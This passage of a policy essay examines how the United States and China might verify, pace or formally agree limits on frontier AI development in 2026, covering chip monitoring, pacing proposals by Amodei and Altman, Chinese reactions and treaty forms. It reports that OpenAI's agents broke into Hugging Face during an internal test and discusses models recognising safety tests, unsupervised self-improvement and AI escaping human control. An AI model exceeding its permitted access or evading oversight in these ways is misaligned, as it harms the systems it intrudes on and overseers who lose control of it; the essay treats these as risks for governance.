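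If someone found a method that needed 200 times less computation, the secret project would catch up at once and all these numbers would become irrelevant. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post asks whether the forecast allows for a rush to build a more brain-like AI. The reply is that large jumps that work with little computing power have been rare. That is a fair reading of the past, but a treaty that lasts for decades gives people more time to make such a jump.

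The project would also have to stay hidden. Half a million H100s would draw about 500 megawatts, though newer chips would need less. Putting all the chips in one place would create one of the largest data centres in the world. Splitting them into sites of 1,000 would make the project much harder to see from space, but it would require 500 buildings, with staff, power connections and links between them. Training across so many sites is slower, although developers are getting better at it.

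### Chips and fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked nuclear material for decades, so treaty designers often start from its methods. In some ways chips are easier to track than nuclear material. Each chip has a serial number and many have a secret key, so inspectors can count them individually, whereas a plant that handles uranium gas has to weigh and sample it. Hidden chips also fall further behind with each new generation, while hidden plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

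In other ways, AI chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, while a chip gives off no such signal. Millions of AI chips also do ordinary commercial work, and an owner can switch one from legal to illegal work by changing the software. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they can't tell what a chip computed last month unless someone kept a record.

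In the IAEA's worst failure, its inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to draw on a wider range of information about each country. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate that only visited declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

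Nuclear inspectors may learn secrets but can't leave with a warhead, whereas an AI inspector with access to the wrong computer might copy a model's weights, which are nearly everything its developer spent billions to make. Training methods and customers' data would also be at risk. A list of data centres would help a government plan sabotage, although the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were. The monitoring devices could themselves contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

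Baker and colleagues propose a way to limit leaks. The inspectors would own and guard a small set of computers, and the country under inspection would control the building around them. The company could put its model and records in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out. Guards would search people at the door and block radio signals. Both sides would have to agree on the tests without letting the company learn how to cheat on them.

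A less ambitious system could use outside auditors instead of foreign inspectors. In the post *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects governments to end up with a more limited version built on such audits. METR is working on prototypes. Auditors would protect secrets better than Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory, but the Chinese government would have to believe their findings.

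### What the two governments could check now

As of late 2026, McGuire is right that a strict limit on training can't be reliably verified. Nobody has shown that the devices for checking what chips do can resist a determined government, and nobody can guarantee finding a hidden site of 10,000 chips. But "impossible" is too strong for agreements in general, because some need no inspectors and others could be checked using satellites and public records.

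| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Can it do so now? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, summits or an exchange of testing methods | Whether the other side takes part | Yes |
| No publication of the most powerful models' weights | Whether the weights appear online | Mostly |
| Safety tests before a public release | How the released model behaves | Partly, since a company could recognise the tests or keep a riskier model for its own use |
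| A limit on the size of data centres | Buildings, cooling and power | Mostly, for large sites that nobody hides |
| A limit on training runs | What all large groups of chips are doing | Not reliably |
| A ban on some kinds of AI research | What researchers are working on | Only through people and partial monitoring |
| Human control of weapons | Orders and software inside the armed forces | No |

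*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* covers possible rules ranging from approving every AI system before use to holding regular summits. It similarly says that only some of them are likely to need checks that could withstand determined cheating.

The last row also shows that governments sometimes make agreements they can't check, as they did with the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Verification matters most when a government would gain from cheating.

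McGuire's strategy needs many of the same tools. An export officer looking for smuggled chips in Malaysia and a treaty inspector looking for hidden chips in China would both want a register of chips, random returns and a reliable way to time a chip's reply. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that could later support an international agreement. If Washington could close the smuggling routes as thoroughly as McGuire wants, it would also have solved part of the problem he considers impossible.

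## Can AI development be slowed without a treaty?

Supporters of pacing want to slow AI development without stopping it, a position between Trump's goal of winning the AI race and MIRI's goal of ending it. Nobody can yet verify a strict limit on AI training well enough for two rivals to rely on it, and supporters of pacing don't want to wait until that is possible. Most of them expect American companies to slow down first, American law to bind the companies that don't, and China to join later.

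In June 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier AI development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's and Amodei's. The signatories warned that AI could start improving faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international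 work on the technical and political tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for preparation for a possible slowdown rather than an immediate one, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* on the blog thezvi. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since people who want a few weeks' delay before each release and people who want a global treaty could both sign. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

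Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as increasingly agreeing that progress may soon have to slow, but believing that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI nevertheless paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost".

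### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", turned the letter's request into a plan. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could learn little about those dangers by studying them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time to run their laboratories better, work on alignment, test models, and study what happens inside them.

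The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access much like an employee's. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

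Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Banks already work with resident government supervisors in a similar way. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the access given so far is less than an employee has, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The second step needs government help, since competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei suggests checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of ability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. He also considers caps on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, but thinks companies could get around these more easily.

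According to NDTV Profit, Amodei describes four tiers of agreement for the third step. The first bans especially dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons. The second requires safety assessments before release, the third limits AI's ability to improve itself, and the fourth slows development as a whole. Amodei thinks the first two are much more achievable, because a government might agree to a limit and secretly ignore it.

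The risk of cheating is smaller in the lower tiers, because neither government gains much by helping terrorists make a pathogen, and outsiders can test a model once it is public. But a limit on self-improvement applies to work inside a laboratory, where a cheater could gain months on its rival without releasing anything. Amodei would therefore keep the American lead through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the US.

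The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research group, objects that a plan built around a closed group of states will struggle with verification and legitimacy. The danger from an AI-designed pathogen doesn't depend on who belongs to the group. This is a good objection to stopping at the second step but a weaker one to starting there, because the companies with the most capable models are American, and a first agreement among them would not require anything from the Chinese government.

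According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Trump refused, and Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

### A clock or a threshold

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for American legislation. Most of the attention went to one of them, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He describes RSI as a range, from using AI to write code for filtering data, which companies have long done, to a model building its successor, which builds the next, with no human understanding the process. He calls the far end of this range "full RSI", says that AI can't yet do it but may be able to soon, and thinks no company should try.

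Under the proposed law, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give people time to study the new model before it helped build the next. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running away, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

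Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve alignment. Smaller-scale work continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. He puts their lead over China at six to 12 months at most.

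Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes its two principles. One is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each of several successive capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman worry that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

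A waiting period is easy to define, but unless the agency steps in, it ends on schedule even if nobody has found out what is wrong with the model. A capability threshold holds a dangerous model back for as long as necessary, but somebody has to measure capability and judge the safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Companies could compare their scores only if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

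Some critics find these measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, then changed the second figure to 85 after the sequel. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Under those assumptions, the 14-day rule would delay that loss of control by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

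On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he asked for in September. The company's rule is only a gesture by comparison, and Amodei himself calls its 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment.

Others doubt that the restraint is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to them would carry legal risk, so the delay probably happened, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects instead that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

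### Does slowing the United States slow China?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. If he is right, the United States could act before reaching an agreement and lose less ground to China than it fears.

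ChinaTalk makes the best case for this view. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy, and estimates that China, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind without this "drafting". Distillation accounts for most of the difference. Training data and practice tasks for models also get much cheaper within months, so a company that waits pays a fraction of what its rival paid. Published methods, stolen secrets and gossip also help Chinese companies keep up.

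The pattern of copying supports the estimate. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on software agents. Alibaba's much larger campaign also targeted software engineering, and software is where Chinese models come closest to American ones. But companies can also improve their models' software skills by trial and error, without copying anyone, because a computer can check whether code works.

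The figure of 13 or 14 months is a calculation, and no one has yet observed how Chinese companies respond when American companies slow down. They could keep learning from models already on the market for some time. The better American companies get at blocking distillation, the less a slowdown would hold China back. OpenAI says testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. If such barriers hold, China will fall further behind, but its pace will then depend less on American progress.

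### How long could one side slow alone?

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That reasoning holds only if the American lead is too small for the US to give up any of it.

Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much there is to spend. Suppose American companies need six months to build each generation of models, a waiting period adds its full length to that, and the lead is seven months. The lead then lasts for

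lead × (time per generation + wait) ÷ wait

if China keeps its present speed. If China loses half as much speed as the United States does, because it has less to copy, the lead lasts twice as long.

| American rule | Time until China catches up, if it doesn't slow | If it slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 8 years | About 16 years |
| 60-day wait | 28 months | 56 months |
| 90-day wait | 21 months | 42 months |
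| Complete stop | 7 months | 14 months |

A wait would probably set developers back less than this, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. That would no longer hold if AI started to speed up its own development. A Chinese company with a model that could build its successor, and no rule against using it, might close the gap in weeks. Amodei thinks a speed limit matters most in that situation, so a wait that causes a tolerable setback now could cause a very large one when it is most useful.

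Limits on compute would also shorten the lead gradually. By the estimate used earlier, each halving of American research compute would take a little over three months off a lead that would be about 13 months without copying. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. A company that now uses 60 percent for research would have to cut that to a third of its current level, which would shorten the lead by about five months. If copying still recovered half of what was left, the gap would be about four months, down from about six and a half. This agrees with ChinaTalk's judgement that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it.

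Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thought America's advantage in compute gave it a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. He was writing about ordinary safety rules, which would shorten it much less than a waiting period would.

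ChinaTalk also considers a milder measure, in which companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If American companies waited an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, and the true gap might even widen. The delay would help against misuse by criminals but not against loss of control inside a laboratory, which can happen before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

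### What Beijing would have to do

In September the Center for American Progress proposed five results for the New York talks:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. a shared definition, narrow at first, of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would justify pacing
3. a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, with a date for its next meeting
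4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment and on controlling AI
5. a statement by Trump and Xi that expressed concern about loss of control and promised talks on pacing

It suggested opening with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, where the Chinese delegates could ask questions. Washington had reportedly floated a weaker idea, asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" against AI-driven cyberattacks.

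The two governments agreed to the first item and to a dialogue that partly resembles the third. They published no definition, no promise to share research and nothing about pacing. The fourth item is also riskier than the Center acknowledges. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model more useful as well as safer, which weakens the Center's argument that better alignment methods give no lasting competitive advantage. The Center makes a stronger case that the United States might gain by publishing some safety methods even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could build those methods into their widely downloaded open models.

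The fullest Chinese response to the slowdown came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, another speaker, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both men supported the new US-China arrangements for reporting incidents. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* summarises the Chinese position as controls without a pause.

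Neither man speaks for the government, and their position leaves more room for restrictions than the headlines suggested. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, The Free Press Journal reported. That would probably include a model that builds its successor unsupervised, which brings Gao close to Amodei on the most dangerous case. Gong looks to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Aviation regulators also keep a new aircraft out of service until its maker shows that it is safe, much as Altman and Brockman would hold back an AI model. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. In that case, a rule that covers only dangerous systems may take effect too late.

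Euronews (2026) doubted in July that a country whose AI models were almost level with America's would agree to slow development. The race models discussed earlier suggest that a country far behind is reluctant too. Beijing has reason to refuse whether it is close behind or far behind, so it matters how much each proposal would require of it.

| Proposal | What it needs from Beijing | Position in early December 2026 |
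|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Nothing | Under way |
| An American law with a 60- to 90-day wait | Nothing at first, though Congress would want to know that China wasn't catching up | Proposed |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Nothing while they bind only American companies; common tests and reporting if they become global | Proposed |
| The Center for American Progress's five results | Talks, a definition, published safety research and a joint statement | Channel and dialogue agreed, the rest not |
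| Kokotajlo's invitation to match | A similar rule for Chinese companies | Depends on an American law |
| Amodei's third and fourth tiers | Limits on work inside its laboratories, and outside checks | No negotiations |

Kokotajlo's order of events has an advantage with Beijing that the others lack. The CCTV-linked post in August demanded that Washington show its rules applied to its own companies before asking anything of Chinese ones. An American speed limit already in force would meet that demand. Washington could promise to keep the limit as long as China kept a similar one.

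Beijing would have less reason to match an American limit that was already letting it catch up, so Washington would have to be willing to lift the limit. Washington would also have to find out whether Chinese laboratories were really observing a waiting period, which would be hard to see from outside because the rule would restrict only which model a laboratory's own researchers could use. Embedded evaluators could check this, but Beijing would have to let them into companies such as DeepSeek, and Washington would have to trust evaluators whom Beijing was willing to admit.

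## What legal form would an agreement take, and who else must join?

If the United States promised to limit the speed of AI development for as long as China kept a similar limit, the two governments would have to decide how formal to make the promise. American law offers four forms.

| Form | Who has to approve it | How long it takes | How a later president can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Months, sometimes years | By giving the notice that the treaty requires |
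| Agreement approved by ordinary law | Majorities in both houses of Congress, and usually 60 senators to force a vote | Months | The same way, though only Congress can repeal the law behind it |
| Executive agreement | The president | Days, once the text is ready | By an announcement, after any notice period |
| Political statement | Nobody else | A day | By ignoring it |

### Easy to sign, easy to leave

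If all 100 US senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate took eight months to approve New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. In 1999 it voted down the treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. George W. Bush took the United States out of a treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Trump left one on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan so that he could recognise Beijing, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who has the power to end a treaty. A long notice period, such as the one year in MIRI's draft treaty, would probably protect China from a sudden American withdrawal better than Senate approval.

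Nixon used the second form in 1972 for the first cap on long-range missiles, which Congress approved by joint resolution about four months after he signed it. This form suits AI because private companies would have to do most of what the agreement required. A president can promise Beijing that American laboratories will wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but would probably need a new law to make them wait. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June govern what foreigners may use, not what a company's American staff do with its own model. With a new law in place, the companies would still have to wait even if a later president abandoned the agreement, unless the government stopped enforcing the law.

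Executive agreements are quick to make, and the United States used them for the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. They are also easy to abandon. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also bars a president from agreeing to a militarily significant limit on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether a cap on AI training would count. Opponents of a cap would say that it does, and the administration has strengthened their case. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

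The published US-China texts on AI look like political statements. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took the same form, so Trump could leave it in 2018 without anyone's permission. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications. Whether it binds them will depend on its wording rather than its title, since the 1963 hotline agreement was also called a memorandum of understanding.

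Congress could also turn a political understanding into American law without mentioning China. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd notes that neither has passed. If they became law, the principle that Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen would have some legal force in the United States.

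### What China's ratification requires

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and "important agreements" to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets every two months. Under a 1990 law, the agreements that need ratification include political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements itself.

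The Communist Party's leaders control what the committee considers, so they could have an agreement ratified within weeks or delay it indefinitely. Most outside analysts think China has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty because it is waiting for the United States to do so.

Washington would therefore worry that China might ratify a limit and secretly ignore it, while Beijing would worry that the next American president might openly abandon it. One AI channel, the Geneva talks, has already ended with a change of administration. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Beijing could count on an executive agreement signed now for about two years. It might reasonably refuse any concession that it could not take back within that time.

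### What American politics would allow

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day he announced "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

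Trump objects to rules made by many countries or by an international body, but he will consider rules that he and Xi make themselves. He also objects to anything that would slow American companies. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Similarly, Bessent told CNBC that the AI race and the rule on military decisions were "two very different" matters, and that the United States must stay ahead in the race. This administration might sign an agreement on how armies use AI or how companies test it, but its statements rule out Amodei's fourth tier, a general slowdown.

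Senators' views on talks with Beijing do not strictly follow party lines. Semafor asked three senators about such talks in May. James Lankford, a Republican, was in favour and wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and expected it to use the talks to steal intellectual property.

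By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, 17 senators wanted a formal agreement with China, not only talks. Their letter to Trump, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, said the agreement should cover developing, testing and using frontier models, with technology to verify that both sides kept it. Seventeen is about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty would need in a full Senate. Other senators might vote for a treaty without having signed the letter, but Blumenthal's answer shows that a treaty's supporters could not count on every Democrat.

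The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Casar said the aim was that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful for humans to control, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

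In the summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on what China does. This would answer Beijing's complaint that Washington asks more of Chinese companies than of its own. But it would also leave American negotiators with little to bargain with, because they could not threaten to lift a permanent ban if China refused to match it. Their remaining means of pressure would be export controls, which Beijing already resents. The bill's definition would also cause trouble, because it covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than most researchers have in mind.

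The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants a pause and a ban, told followers that Congress could not wait until 2027.

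### Five places to negotiate

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Who distrusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries alone | The United States and China | Whatever both accept for themselves | Other countries, which fear a bargain at their expense |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Recommendations, unless the Security Council acts | Washington, which rejects global regulation of AI |
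| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Cooperation and possibly rules for its members | Washington, because China leads it |
| US-led coalition | Proposed for the G7 countries and partners | Shared standards, access to models and trade in chips | Beijing, because it would shut China out of the chip trade |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and Japan | Common testing methods, none of them binding | Beijing, because China is not a member |

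Xi asks for an important role for the United Nations, where China has many friends among poorer countries. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, both confined to non-military uses. Neither can impose rules. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto there, so it could not enforce a limit against either of them. The UN has been useful for easier things, such as the General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, when the United States and China co-sponsored each other's. Technology executives urged the UN to act on the day Sanders and Casar published their bill, according to the headline of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

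The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese initiative. Xi Jinping said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to inspect or punish. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and the news site Arab48 also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Apart from China, none of these countries makes leading AI models or the best chips. The organisation could influence how AI is used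 in much of the world, but it has little power over the companies that build it.

Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition on 17 June at a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models, the dangers of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Sam Altman suggested an international forum, which China could more easily join, to set globally accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. The lunch produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

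The United States and nine partners have since acted on part of the idea. On 15 November they signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, under an American initiative called Pax Silica. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not among them, although no group can control the supply of advanced chips without both.

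The network of safety institutes, founded in San Francisco in November 2024, is the most technical of the five. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Countries could agree on shared testing methods more easily if the network worked with China's own association, perhaps with Britain's institute as a go-between.

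### How many countries a limit needs

The United States and China could set up a hotline, or make a promise about how their armed forces use AI, without any other country joining. A waiting period for frontier companies could also begin with just these two, because the strongest models come from them. Trump said in May that other countries were "way behind", according to Anews' *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (2026).

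The number of countries that must join an agreement to limit training depends on how low the limit is. An H100 does about 7.8 × 10^21 useful operations in 90 days, so dividing each limit by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in that time. The costs are based on $30,000 a chip, as before.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
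| 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft | About 130 | $4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, the compute test in China's draft export rules | About 13,000 | $390 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 130,000 | $3.9 billion |

A university or a medium-sized company could afford to break the first limit, so nearly every country would have to enforce it. Only a few governments and very large companies could break the third without being noticed as big new buyers of chips. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore has the United States and China lead a wider coalition. Better algorithms would push any fixed limit towards the first row, so more members would be needed over time.

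Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals also requires more than two countries. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a French or Canadian company with a strong enough model could still publish its own. Mallaby expects such countries to go along with an agreement, and for now he is probably right.

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan matter most because chipmaking depends on them. The American lead in AI chips already relies partly on these countries. In June Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that American and allied export controls were a significant reason Chinese chips were falling further behind. If these countries agreed to sell only to members of an agreement, outsiders would struggle to build a large AI project. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed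 out.

Taiwan would be hard to include because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not sign an agreement that treated it as a state. Other international bodies have worked around this. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still check its nuclear material although it has no seat at the agency. Inspectors could track chips leaving Taiwanese factories under a similar arrangement, if Beijing did not use the negotiations to press its claim to the island.

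Other countries, including the five named in Washington's November chip rule, could host a secret or rival project. These five are not all aligned with the same superpower. Singapore has signed the Pax Silica declaration, while Indonesia and Brazil have joined the organisation in Shanghai. The Gulf states have the money and energy for very large sites. Russia has fewer chips, but neither superpower could easily force a nuclear-armed country to open a data centre to inspection.

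Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If he meant it, inspectors would have fewer foreign sites to visit, but Plan A could not then put American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach.

### Starting with two

Two countries can finish negotiating a text sooner than 193, and no agreement on frontier AI would mean much without the United States and China. The 17 senators wrote that many countries would have to cooperate but that the effort "must start with" these two. Sun Chenghao, writing from Beijing in the essays by Xiao and colleagues, says much the same. Sun denies that cooperation would create a "G2", a world run by two powers, and wants the risk categories the two countries work out to suit a wider range of countries.

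Other countries have reason to doubt such assurances. In June, an order from Washington led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, which showed how quickly one government could cut off users worldwide. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said that Europe and Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would pay for American models that Washington might shut off at any moment.

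American allies also worry about what else might be negotiated. After the Beijing summit in May, Senate Foreign Relations Democrats accused Trump of making "minimal and reversible" deals without coordinating with allies, and of failing to defend American support for Taiwan. They were criticizing the summit as a whole, but an AI agreement reached the same way would attract the same suspicion. Countries left out could build their own frontier models as insurance, and the two powers would then need the agreement of each country that succeeded.

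The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the benefits and drawbacks of starting with two powers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return, and the final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear power and talks on disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined. China, which had condemned the superpowers' nuclear treaties as an attempt to keep a monopoly, did not join until 1992. India refused to join because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons but denied them to everyone else. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974.
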